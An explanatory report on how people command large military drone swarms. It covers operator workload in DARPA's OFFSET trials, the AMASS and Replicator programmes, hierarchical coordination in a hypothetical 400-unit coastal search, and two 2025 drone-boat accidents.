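Sudden changes in a swarm's size may add to the operator's workload. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. After the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to find the task at least as hard as when the size stayed the same. After the swarm grew by two or four, they generally found the task no harder, and sometimes easier. With changes of eight or more, these effects faded, but people made more mistakes after an increase.

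Hunt and colleagues suggest adding units gradually. Launching in waves would partly achieve this, but the smallest waves that Brown and Adams simulated had ten drones, well above the small steps in the experiment. Software can also often watch for a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues admit, so their results may not apply to a commander who is busy giving orders. They add that the number of units a person can manage depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

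### Did one person supervise a hundred units?

The "100 robots" in the title of the Adams paper include simulated ones. On 16 November, 91 real units were in the launch area, and the commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated units, and by the end of the shift the commander had used 103 different units, though not necessarily all at the same time. Simulated units are easier to supervise because they never block one another and nobody has to change their batteries.

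The table compares this shift with the other two that Adams and colleagues analyse in detail.

| CCAST, November 2021 | 16 November | 17 November, midday | 18 November, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units active at once | Exact peak not stated; 103 different units used | More than 100 at one stage, all simulated | Not reliably logged; 110 different units used |
| Simulated units | 30 | Between 30 and 125 | 50 |
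| People needed | One commander, plus field staff | One commander, plus field staff | Two commanders, plus field staff |
| Levels of command | Commander, groups, units | Commander, groups, units | Two commanders, groups, units |
| Jamming | None reported | None reported, but the network failed repeatedly | None reported, but the network failed repeatedly |
| Human interventions | No total; orders to free blocked drones, battery changes, revivals | No total; repeated restarts, recall of failing drones | No total; repeated restarts, many units picked by hand |

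On 17 November the team planned to launch 118 real units, but network problems and wind prevented it. On 18 November 140 real units were ready, and two commanders shared them. None of the three shifts clearly shows one person with 100 real units in motion.

The companies' own figures are higher. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones, a combination that matches none of the shifts Adams and colleagues list. Taranta and colleagues, writing for Northrop Grumman, claim that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. If that is right, one person directed far more real vehicles than in any CCAST shift above. As with Perdix, though, the number of vehicles is a poor measure of the operator's workload.

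The Adams study is still worth taking seriously, because its commanders faced cold, gales, dead radio links and falling drones, which are rare in laboratory studies. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, yet the commanders stayed below the overload threshold about 97 per cent of the time. Some causes of overload also look fixable. For example, a dispatcher that kept real and simulated units apart would have saved the commanders a lot of selecting units by hand.

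The sample is only two people, and both had helped to build the system. They knew which faults to expect and could sometimes repair them during a shift. A soldier with a few weeks' training might be overloaded much more often, or might trust the display when it was wrong. The study measured the commanders' workload, but not how many tags the swarm missed. The tags were also easy for cameras to recognise. Adams and colleagues expect that less certain identifications could add to the commander's work, and that live video would too. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a "first step" and not a final solution.

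### Two swarms in one town

In the last days at Fort Campbell, both teams deployed their swarms at the same time. By Adams and colleagues' count, they had 321 real vehicles ready on the final afternoon. The swarms collaborated little, although DARPA called these "combined collaborative operations". The organisers gave each team half of the town. CCAST received only the positions of the other team's vehicles, and the extra data made its interface slower to respond.

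CCAST's two commanders divided their half in the same way, one taking the west and the other the east. The researchers measured only one commander's workload that afternoon. That commander was never overloaded and said that sharing the job had made it easier. The other felt busier than usual, partly because it was hard to tell which of them had caused something that happened near the boundary.

Drawing a line on a map keeps two swarms apart and takes the operators almost no effort. But if the Northrop Grumman swarm had lost ten drones, its operator could not have sent CCAST's dispatcher a request to search the remaining buildings, because the two systems could not pass tasks to each other.

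## DARPA's AMASS: giving orders to several swarms at once

In November 2022, DARPA asked industry for a common language for commanding swarms of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles together, under a programme called Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS). A year earlier, the two OFFSET swarms had operated in the same town but had not worked together. Much of AMASS is secret, and DARPA has published no results, but open research explains fairly well how orders can pass down through several levels of swarms and what can go wrong in the process.

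### What DARPA asked for

An opponent with long-range missiles, air defences and good sensors can make a region too dangerous for ships and aircraft to enter. Planners call this anti-access/area denial. AMASS was supposed to overcome it across a whole theatre, meaning a large region of military operations. A DARPA spokesperson told The Debrief that the programme would use existing small, cheap vehicles and concentrate on command and control. An official told potential bidders that DARPA would consider underwater vehicles.

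The idea drew on an earlier DARPA programme, System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU). According to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for AMASS Program* (2022), DARPA said it had found through SESU that large numbers of mixed autonomous swarms make such missions possible. Yet DARPA wrote, in a passage quoted by DroneDJ, that existing swarms "have yet to achieve the large-scale, dynamic autonomy" they would need against a major power. So SESU seems to have supported the concept without producing a control system that worked at the intended scale.

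A fuller copy of the notice, *Autonomous Multi-domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS)*, calls for a "distributed" control system with open software and hardware interfaces. Presumably the software would run in several places, so that losing one headquarters would not stop the whole system, and manufacturers could connect new vehicles without rewriting the rest of the software.

DARPA's spokesperson described the central technical challenge as planning with a human in the loop and limiting what the swarms do on their own. The limits included geofences, which are virtual boundaries that units may not cross, and automatic ways to end a mission. The software also needed permission and a required level of confidence before taking certain actions, and had to switch to a safe mode if communications failed. "Human in the loop" here refers to the planning, so a person who approves a plan and its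 limits does not necessarily approve each action that follows.

### A contract with no public winner

The Debrief and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to enhance unmanned vehicle swarms* report $78 million in funding for one contractor, while DroneDJ reports $75 million. DARPA urged bidders to form teams because the work was complex. It planned a first phase and an optional second one, and proposals were due on 10 February 2023. No public source appears to name the winner or confirm that DARPA awarded the contract.

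DARPA planned to hold some live tests of AMASS outside the contiguous United States. It told bidders that hardware, software and raw data would stay unclassified as far as possible, but that test scenarios and results would be secret. So if AMASS has flown, the public does not know how many units took part, how many people ran them, whether anyone jammed the radios or how often an operator had to step in.

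The budget papers do not show whether AMASS is still running either. HigherGov's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, a summary from a company that compiles federal budget data, describes a DARPA budget line that received $867 million in fiscal 2025 and nothing in the 2026 request, because DARPA moved its projects to a new line. DARPA requested $1.73 billion for the new line, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The unclassified part includes command and control over links with very little bandwidth, which a swarm of swarms would need, but the summary does not mention AMASS. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) reports that $974 million of the line is for a single classified project. The whole AMASS contract would be 8 per cent of that, so the project could easily include AMASS. AMASS could also have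 ended, or continued under another name.

### Four hundred units along a coast

To see what a common command language would have to express, suppose 400 units have to search a strip of coastal water for a missing fishing boat. The strip is 100 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, and a planner has divided it into one-kilometre squares. The units form 20 swarms of 20, and the swarms form five groups of four. Each group has three swarms of aircraft and one of small boats. For simplicity, assume any unit can search a square in 20 minutes and stay out for 90 minutes.

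Two levels of software sit between the commander and the units. A swarm coordinator is a program that runs aboard one of the units and directs a swarm. A group coordinator is a similar program that directs four swarm coordinators.

The commander enters a goal and two limits: search every square within an hour, stay clear of a nearby airfield, and let no aircraft descend below 50 metres without approval. The commander's software gives each group 20 kilometres of coast. Each group coordinator divides its stretch into four rectangles, five kilometres by four, and each swarm coordinator divides its rectangle among its 20 units, which plan their own routes. That makes 425 orders in all, but the commander's software sends only five and no coordinator sends more than 20. Each order includes the limits, which a coordinator may tighten, for instance by keeping its aircraft further from the airfield,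 but may not relax.

Coordinators summarise reports before passing them up. A unit reports its position, its battery level and how much of its square it has searched. The swarm coordinator condenses 20 of these reports into one, such as "18 units working, 60 per cent searched, 25 minutes left". Each group coordinator then combines four swarm summaries into one, so the commander reads five summaries instead of 400 reports.

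The system also needs rules about who may change what. One possible set for this search is:

| Level | Decides | May change alone | Must refer upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Goal, area, deadline, limits | Any of these, within orders received | Searches outside the assigned coast |
| Group coordinator | Which swarm searches which rectangle | Boundaries between its swarms; loans of units between them | A finish after the deadline; a need for units from another group |
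| Swarm coordinator | Which unit searches which square | Squares of lost units; a second look at a sighting | Too few units to finish in time; a probable find |
| Unit | Route, speed and height within the limits | Swerving to avoid a collision; returning on a low battery | A square it cannot finish; any sighting; a descent below 50 metres |

Suppose a swarm loses three of its 20 aircraft at the start. The other 17 finish their squares after 20 minutes, and the swarm coordinator can, on its own, assign three of them to the leftover squares. The swarm finishes after 40 minutes plus a little flying time. If it loses 14 aircraft instead, the remaining six would need 80 minutes, so the swarm coordinator has to refer the problem to the group coordinator. After 20 minutes a neighbouring swarm has finished, and the group coordinator sends eight of its aircraft to help with the 14 squares still to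 do. Even with ten minutes for the transfer, they finish within the hour. The commander does not have to do anything in either case.

Now an aircraft spots something orange in the water, and its software estimates a 60 per cent chance that it is a boat. The swarm coordinator sends a second aircraft with a better camera, which raises the estimate to 90 per cent. That is above the threshold the commander set for an alert, so the sighting goes to the commander, who approves a descent for a closer look. The commander is in the loop for the descent because it needs approval, but is on the loop for almost everything else, supervising and able to intervene.

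*Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a study of control methods for large groups, describes such layers in general terms. The top layer turns a goal such as patrolling a region into a group behaviour, the middle layer turns that into behaviour for each vehicle, and the lowest layer steers the vehicle. The top layer is the most abstract and can be slow, because the overall situation changes slowly. Bychkov (2026) gives timings for his own three-level design in *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*. A single aircraft reacts within 10 to 50 milliseconds, a group replans every 0.1 to 1 second, and the mission level works in cycles of 1 to 10 seconds. These are design values for a system that he analyses on paper.

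Bychkov also gives tasks from the operator priority over tasks the swarm finds for itself. Otherwise a swarm that kept detecting driftwood could spend its hour inspecting it and never finish its squares.

### Why nobody computes the best plan

Giving 20 units one square each is easy for a computer, even though there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to do it, because well-known methods find the best one without trying them all. The problem is much harder when each unit has to visit several places in a sensible order. Four aircraft can divide 20 inlets among themselves, counting the order of visits, in about 4.3 × 10²¹ ways. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 130,000 years. Good software can rule out most of the plans without checking them, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly as the number of places grows. By the time the software found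 it, a battery or a radio would have failed, and the software would have to solve a different problem.

Auctions give up the guarantee of the best plan in return for speed. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a widely used method, the units hold the auction among themselves, without an auctioneer:

1. Each unit makes a list of tasks for itself. It first adds the task it scores highest on, then the one that would add most to its total given what is already on the list, and so on.
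2. For each task it bids the amount the task adds to its score.
3. Neighbouring units exchange the highest bids they know of and who made them.
4. A unit that someone has outbid drops the task, along with everything it added to the list later, and fills the gaps with new bids.
5. The units repeat this until nothing changes.

The fourth step throws away so much because the later bids depended on the earlier ones. A unit may have bid high for a second inlet only because that inlet was next to the first, and once the unit loses the first, the second is out of its way.

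The resulting assignment can score well below the best one. Suppose each of two aircraft can search one bay. The first scores 10 for the north bay and 9 for the south, and the second scores 9 for the north and 1 for the south. The first aircraft bids 10 for the north bay and wins it, so the second gets the south bay and the total is 11. If they had swapped bays, the total would have been 18. But if the units agree on the facts, and no task becomes more valuable because a unit already has others, the total is always at least half of the best possible.

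Auctions also take time, and nested groups shorten them. In the worst case, the number of rounds is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two most distant units. Suppose each unit can reach only the squares around its own by radio. One auction for the whole coast would have 400 tasks and 99 hops, and at ten rounds a second it could last 66 minutes, longer than the search. An auction within one swarm has 20 tasks and four hops, so it takes at most eight seconds, and all 20 swarms can hold theirs at once. Most auctions settle well before the worst case, but a single auction for the whole coast would still take much longer.

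This arrangement is less efficient at the boundaries between swarms. If the nearest free aircraft to a square belongs to a neighboring swarm, it cannot bid, and another aircraft has to fly further. The group coordinator can hold a second auction in which its four swarms bid for blocks of leftover squares, but it has to rely on summaries to estimate what each swarm can do.

### Jobs that need a mixed team

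So far every task has needed only one unit. Suppose the commander wants to inspect a capsized boat and needs a small vessel to get close to it, an aircraft with a thermal camera, and a second aircraft to relay their messages. Researchers call forming such teams "coalition formation". *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) defines it as dividing the robots into sub-teams that do not overlap, so that they can carry out several tasks at once.

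A swarm of 20 contains more than a million possible teams, and one of 400 contains about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. The software has to choose among them and also plan when each team meets, because a boat can't be in two places at once. *Heterogeneous Coalition Formation and Scheduling with Multi-Skilled Robots* (2023) addresses both problems together, for robots with different skills. It presents two methods. One finds the best answer but scales poorly with the number of robots, tasks and skills. The other is approximate but can handle hundreds of each, which would in principle be enough for the coast.

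Mixed teams also weaken the guarantee behind auctions. In many tasks, each extra unit helps a little less than the one before, and Bychkov assumes this in his mathematics. But a job that needs three units gains nothing until the third arrives. An auction that values units one at a time would place no value on sending the first, and the guarantee of at least half the best possible result no longer applies. Designers can get round this by letting whole teams bid, but then the auction must again deal with an enormous number of possible teams.

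Somebody also has to specify what each job requires, and several mixtures of robots may do a job equally well. For example, two aircraft with ordinary cameras might replace one with a thermal camera. The software in the 2021 study infers such alternatives from examples of teams that experts put together, then picks the one that suits the robots available. This approach might fit a military setting, where an experienced search coordinator can more easily give examples of good teams than write a formula for one.

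Software that learns to form teams by trial and error has had mixed success. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark based on factory robots, tested three common learning methods. Two of them, IPPO and MAPPO, had many more failed attempts to form a team at medium difficulty than at hard, even though the last step always took four robots in the hard version and sometimes only two in the medium one. The hard version allowed only one product in progress at a time, so fewer jobs competed for the same robots. The third method, QMIX, hardly ever formed a team. The middle level of Bychkov's design borrows from QMIX to decide how much credit each aircraft gets. Results from a simulated factory may not carry over to a coast, but they are a reason to test that part of his design early.

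For the 400 units, this suggests that a group coordinator should assemble only one or two mixed teams at once. Otherwise one team could hold the only boat and another the only thermal camera, each waiting for what the other has. The drawback is that other sightings have to wait.

### When a coordinator drops out

A nested system depends on its coordinators. If each of the 20 swarms has one coordinator, and each coordinator has a one in ten chance of failing during the search, two swarms will lose theirs on average. The units in those swarms can still finish their own squares, but the squares of any missing units won't be reassigned.

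One remedy is for the units to elect a replacement. When they stop hearing from the coordinator for, say, five seconds, they choose a new one by a fixed rule, such as picking the unit with the most battery charge. If the wait is too short, a brief radio fade can trigger a needless election, but a long wait leaves the swarm drifting without direction. The old coordinator may also come back and keep issuing orders, so each new coordinator can take a higher number than the last, and units ignore orders with a number lower than the current coordinator's. These steps take time and add messages to a network that is probably already in trouble.

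In *sVIRGO*, Huang (2026) proposes keeping several coordinators active from the start. His design has five layers, and only the bottom one consists of physical machines. The other four layers are roles that software assigns to those machines, and one machine can hold several. When a region has too few active coordinators, nearby machines pick another without going through the top layer. He expects almost no delay in recovery.

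If each swarm has three coordinators, each with the same one in ten chance of failure, all three fail in one swarm out of a thousand. The chance that any of the 20 swarms loses all of its coordinators is about 2 per cent. But a gust or a jammer can disable three neighbouring aircraft together, so the spares should fly well apart. The three must also keep identical records and avoid giving different orders. Huang works for a technology company in Hangzhou, and his claims rest on analysis and on simulations of up to a million drones. Trials in which real swarms lose coordinators at several levels would be more convincing, but none appear to have been published.

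### Two claims on one stretch of water

Suppose the orange object drifts towards the line between two swarms, and both send aircraft. Each aircraft can still avoid the others by itself. Bychkov's design protects such reactions by preventing learning from altering part of the control software, and by checking for emergencies before every mission task. That prevents a collision, but both swarms keep using aircraft on the same object.

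The lowest coordinator above both swarms is the natural one to settle a dispute over an object. The 20 swarms along the coast have 19 boundaries. At 15 of them, both neighbours belong to the same group, so its group coordinator can decide. At the other four, the dispute goes to the commander's software. While they wait, the swarms can follow a fixed rule, such as letting the first to report the object keep it. This is quick, but the object may stay with a swarm that has no thermal camera when the other swarm has one.

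Claims on areas need more care than claims on objects. If one swarm hands a square to another and the message is lost, each may record the other as responsible, and neither will search it. So the first swarm should keep the square until the second confirms that it has taken over. If the confirmation is lost, both will search the square, which wastes 20 minutes but doesn't leave it unsearched.

### Good averages, bad searches

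Summaries make nested control possible, but they can also hide a crucial fact. Suppose each of 20 swarms reports that it has searched 19 of its 20 squares. The commander sees 95 per cent and is satisfied. But the 20 unsearched squares all contain steep inlets, where cliffs blocked the cameras and where a damaged fishing boat would shelter. No swarm coordinator has made a mistake, since each could reasonably treat one missed square as a minor problem.

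To prevent this, each report can list the unsearched squares and the reason for each. The commander's software could then detect that "view blocked" occurs 20 times, always beside a cliff. This makes the reports longer, and someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions to include. A coordinator could also forward a few random raw images from each swarm, which would reveal problems nobody had thought to list, such as salt on the lenses. That takes far more bandwidth, and a person or a program has to look at the images. The OFFSET commanders already struggled to find out what individual units were doing, and a display that showed only summaries might have made this even harder.

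### Delays that add up

Messages also wait at every level. If a swarm coordinator handles reports every second, a group coordinator every ten seconds and the commander's software every 30, a request can take 41 seconds to reach the commander. The commander might then need 20 seconds to decide, and the answer could take up to 11 seconds to get back to the unit, for a total wait of up to 72 seconds. A motorboat moving at ten metres a second would cover 720 metres in that time.

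Bychkov's example allows less time, 4.5 seconds in total. The mission level tests a new strategy in a simulation in five half-second steps, then takes two seconds to send it out. This assumes that the links work and that no person has to approve the change.

Designers could make every level report ten times as often, but that would mean ten times as many messages. Letting urgent reports skip the queue takes fewer messages, although if a glint on the waves counts as urgent, hundreds of false alarms will skip it too. The commander can also give permission in advance. For example, a unit might be allowed to follow a boat up to a kilometre into the next swarm's area, as long as it tells that swarm. It then doesn't have to wait for an answer, but its own square goes unwatched, and the commander has to foresee which permissions will be safe. DARPA's demand for geofences, confidence levels and permissions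 seems aimed at this kind of decision.

### One network, two plans

Suppose a headland cuts the radio link between the second and third groups. The commander, who is with the first two groups, can still reach their 160 units but not the other 240. Each side may treat the other as failed and send its free units to search the other's squares.

Bychkov lets both sides keep working when the network splits. Each part elects its own leader and keeps its own copy of a shared task board. The board stores its data so that copies merge into the same result, whatever order the updates arrive in. This works well for recording which squares have been searched, because the merged list contains every square on either copy. However, if units on both sides search the same square, merging the records can't recover the battery power used by the duplicate search.

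The alternative is to let only one side make new plans, for instance the side with at least three of the five group coordinators. At most one side can have three, so there is never more than one new plan. The other side can only finish its current orders and go home, so its units may be idle when they are needed most. In this example the commander is on the smaller side, so the larger side would replan without a human.

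The better rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Searching a square twice is harmless, so both sides can continue. An action that nobody can undo should wait for the commander, whichever side has the majority. This approach is consistent with DARPA's condition that AMASS software should fail into a safe mode, whatever the state of communications.

### Hierarchy against a flat network

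In a flat network, such as the one in the Perdix test, no unit ranks above another. The main argument against using one for 400 units is radio traffic. Relaying messages through neighbours reduces the number of links, but the units then have to keep track of routes. Huang notes that some methods regularly broadcast route updates, which fill the channel as the network grows, while others look for a route only when needed, which takes longer. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) warns that, in swarms of thousands, routing and steering messages could together use up all the available capacity.

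*Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) offers the closest thing to a numerical comparison. In its simulation, a language model switches drones between centralised, hierarchical and "holonic" control. Under holonic control, each group acts both as a whole and as part of something larger. The thresholds are 14 drones for hierarchical control and 42 for holonic control. By those figures, 400 drones would be far too many for central control.

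But the result of this comparison follows partly from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that each centrally controlled drone uses ten watts plus another five for every drone in the swarm, or 2,010 watts per drone in a swarm of 400. For the hierarchy, it assumes that the number of clusters grows with the square root of the swarm's size, so energy use rises more slowly. These formulas may be reasonable, but they describe an imagined radio rather than a measured one, so the figures of 14 and 42 are not a sound basis for buying real drones. The study also tests hierarchy against central control, and provides less evidence about a flat network.

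Hierarchy also has a weakness, according to the 2025 paper on bio-inspired networks. When a unit needs information from a unit in another cluster, the route between them can be inefficient. If the missing boat is moving along the coast at ten metres a second, it would enter a new swarm's area about every eight minutes. Four of the 19 handovers between swarms would also be between groups. These would go up to the commander's software and down again, even though the two aircraft may be only a few hundred metres apart and could communicate directly in a flat network.

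Units on either side of a boundary can use a direct link for such cases and report the handover to the coordinators afterwards. The coordinators' records will then be out of date for a few seconds, which does little harm. The same reasoning supports combining flat and hierarchical control for the whole search. Control would be flat within each swarm, where 20 units can easily keep in touch, and hierarchical above that. This arrangement also suits a human commander best, because fan-out, the number of units one person can control, falls quickly when that person has to attend to units individually.

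The evidence for the mixture is still thin and comes mostly from theory and simulations. The published flights at Fort Campbell and elsewhere used one or two levels and never compared the alternatives with the same vehicles and tasks. Work on the flat approach also continues under DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, which excludes research that would only slightly improve current practice. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) links such work to the goal of having a few operators direct many robots. DARPA does not appear to have said whether DICE builds on AMASS.

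Even the direct handover of a moving boat requires both aircraft to describe it in the same way. If one maker's software reports a position, a speed and a confidence level, and the other's reports only a position, the second swarm may receive the boat's last position without the information it needs to predict where to look next.

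## Replicator: shared control software and networks for mixed fleets

In August 2023 the Pentagon gave its Replicator initiative two years to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles. The vehicles came from many makers, so Replicator's managers soon faced the practical problem of making different makers' software work together, which had been a research problem in AMASS.

In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) acknowledge that Hicks announced Replicator's goal before anyone had chosen the vehicles. They are hardly neutral, since Kathleen Hicks launched the program as deputy defence secretary and Aaron Sherman wrote her speeches. Hicks approved a first batch in December 2023 and a second in the summer of 2024, and only the second put much emphasis on software for communications, command and control, and cooperation between different types of unit. Anyone who proposed other additions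 to the second batch had to find the money for them, but Hicks exempted the software from this rule. Presumably no single service was eager to pay for software whose main use was to connect its vehicles to those of the other services.

There was also no obvious standard to adopt. In March 2024, seven months after the launch, DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, was still asking industry and others which standards and protocols had been shown to work for mixed fleets, in *What open architectures, standards, and communication protocols exist* (2024).

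### Software, nine months before the deadline

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which ran Replicator day to day, announced two sets of software contracts on 20 November 2024. For the first, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), it chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*. For the second, Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT), it chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI to keep the units connected. Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* (2024) reports 165 proposals for ACT and 130 for ORIENT. DIU did not disclose the contracts' value.

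In its call for ACT proposals, DIU asked for software that could prioritise missions, manage communications and merge reports from different sensors into a single track for each object, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*. Without merging, five sightings of one fishing boat could appear on the map as five boats. DIU also wanted a display from which people could manage hundreds of vehicles, even where jamming or distance interfered with navigation and radio.

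ORIENT dealt with the underlying network, which had to link hundreds or thousands of units across great distances at sea for the Pacific Fleet, according to DiNardo (2024) in *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea*. DIU planned to combine long-distance links with local mesh networks so that a group could keep working when its long-distance link failed.

DIU bought this software separately from the vehicles. Aditi Kumar, a DIU deputy director, explained in Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) that this required open designs owned by the government, so that the same program could be upgraded and installed on all kinds of hardware. She added that the hardware might then need fixes of its own. With this approach, the Pentagon can replace a poor control program without replacing the boats. But because one company builds the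 boat and another writes the software that steers it, neither may understand the whole system.

### What the companies had shown

L3Harris presented its control software, AMORPHOUS, in February 2025 and claimed that one interface could operate thousands of units at once, including those of other manufacturers (L3Harris, 2025). *L3Harris Unveils AMORPHOUS C2 Software* (Davis, 2025) reports that the company's executives told reporters AMORPHOUS had controlled a few systems so far and that thousands were the aim. In government-run tests, the company had shown that the software could control several types of vehicle in different domains. The tests are useful evidence that AMORPHOUS can connect to vehicles of different makes, but they show very little about how it would perform with a hundred or a thousand units.

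The design itself is sensible. Munoz reports in *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability* that the operator gives the swarm a task, and its members divide the work and cover for losses among themselves, much as Perdix drones were meant to. The messages are "thin", and L3Harris compared them to text messages on a phone. A 160-character text message takes up 1,120 bits, so 400 units each sending one every second would need about 450,000 bits a second. If each unit sent video at two million bits a second instead, the network would have to carry nearly 1,800 times as much. But thin messages, like a coordinator's summaries, can omit a crucial fact.

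In a press release carried by ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), Anduril promised to coordinate thousands of units without reliable communications or satellite navigation. The tests it listed for Defense One were far smaller. In a Pacific Fleet exercise, Navy operators used its Lattice software to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds, and in an Army test a single soldier managed a team of several aircraft. Both accounts come from the company, and the Navy total includes data feeds, even though connecting a feed is much easier than directing a vehicle.

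### What Replicator delivered

Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* reports that in January 2025 the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 units, more than half of them a single model, the Switchblade 600 one-way attack drone. It also reports that military leaders were still trying to make the drones resist jamming and operate "in synchrony", and were planning a "dress rehearsal" in which the different systems would work together.

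Replicator seems to have delivered hundreds of units by its August 2025 deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator, said at a Brookings Institution event that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" and had thousands more on contract, some still on the assembly line. The Pentagon declined to confirm this to DefenseScoop (*DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives "only hundreds", but it relies on a former official, apparently Allen at the same event. Allen had left earlier that summer, so the total at the deadline may have been somewhat higher, but it would have needed to be several times higher to meet the goal.

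*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen nevertheless considered the goal on track when he left. Hicks and Sherman say it was also on track in January 2025, when Hicks left office. They argue that Replicator was meant to teach the Pentagon to buy faster as well as to buy drones, and their argument has merit. They put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, and Congress later provided far more for similar systems. But buying units faster doesn't make them work together.

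The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 September 2025 that the Pentagon had transferred Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, after what DroneXL (2025) summarises as technical failures and procurement missteps. The newspaper's sources said the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies. In a 2024 exercise called Project Kahuna, drones connected by Anduril's software sometimes had trouble coordinating once they were out of the operator's sight. Other participants called the programme largely a success and the setbacks normal. Both views could be right, since an experimental programme ought to have failures, but Replicator was also meant to deliver a working fleet by a fixed date.

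### Two accidents off California

The most detailed public evidence about Replicator's software comes from two accidents with drone boats in the summer of 2025.

On 23 June, support vessels were towing several Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft out of Channel Islands Harbor to test control software from L3Harris and Anduril. BlackSea Technologies builds these boats, which are about five metres long. Their engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. Katrina Manson describes the three-minute incident that followed in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released one boat's safety lock, and its autonomy mode somehow came on. The L3Harris software required the boat to keep 80 metres away from all other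 objects, so it sped off while still tied to its towboat. It swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water, then turned back towards the capsized vessel at speed. Another captain steered his boat between the two, and a third towboat picked up the man in the water, who escaped serious injury.

The 80-metre distance rule makes sense in open water, but a boat on a tow line, which was presumably shorter than that, cannot reach the required distance however hard it pulls. The lock and the distance rule may each have worked as intended, and the danger came from combining them in a situation that neither designer had considered.

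The Navy's account is shorter but consistent with this. It told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

In July, during another Navy test off California, a boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, published them on 20 August and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approached at high speed, hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards. The published accounts do not make clear whether it failed to detect the stalled boat, detected it too late,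 or predicted that it would move.

Reuters, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge, attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. On boats of this kind, the maker's controls typically run the engine and rudder, and the autonomy software sends them commands such as a heading and a speed. If a command to slow down is lost and the maker's controls keep following the last one they received, the boat continues at full speed while the autonomy software operates as if it were slowing.

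A common safeguard is to cut a boat's engine unless a new order arrives about every half second. That protects against a runaway boat, but a brief fault then leaves a boat stopped in the path of the others. The others need to detect immediately that it has stopped, by radio if possible and with their own sensors if not.

DIU then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. Reuters did not say whether this was the ACT contract. The pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault. The company told Manson that the operator who made the mistake in June did not work for it, and Reuters did not report whose software was controlling the boats in July. The Navy stopped the June test for a safety review. Manson reports that engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently,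 and that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons.

The next table sets these two tests beside the demonstrations that the companies cited.

| | Lattice, Pacific Fleet exercise | AMORPHOUS, before February 2025 | Drone boats, June 2025 | Drone boats, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units active at once | More than a dozen, counting data feeds (company claim) | "A few" (company claim) | Not published | At least two; total not published |
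| Simulated units | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| People needed | Not published | Not published | Total not published; included at least three towboat captains and a dock operator | Not published |
| Levels of command | Not published | Operator, swarm, units by design | Not published | Not published |
| Jamming | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
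| Human interventions | Not published | Not published | Rescue of a captain; test stopped | Attempt to restart a stalled boat |

### Who controls the boat

In June, the dock operator, the maker's controls and the L3Harris software could each affect what the boat did, but the towboat captain, who was in the most danger, could not. Mixed fleets make confusion over who controls a vehicle more likely, because every maker tends to supply its own controller and the shared software adds another.

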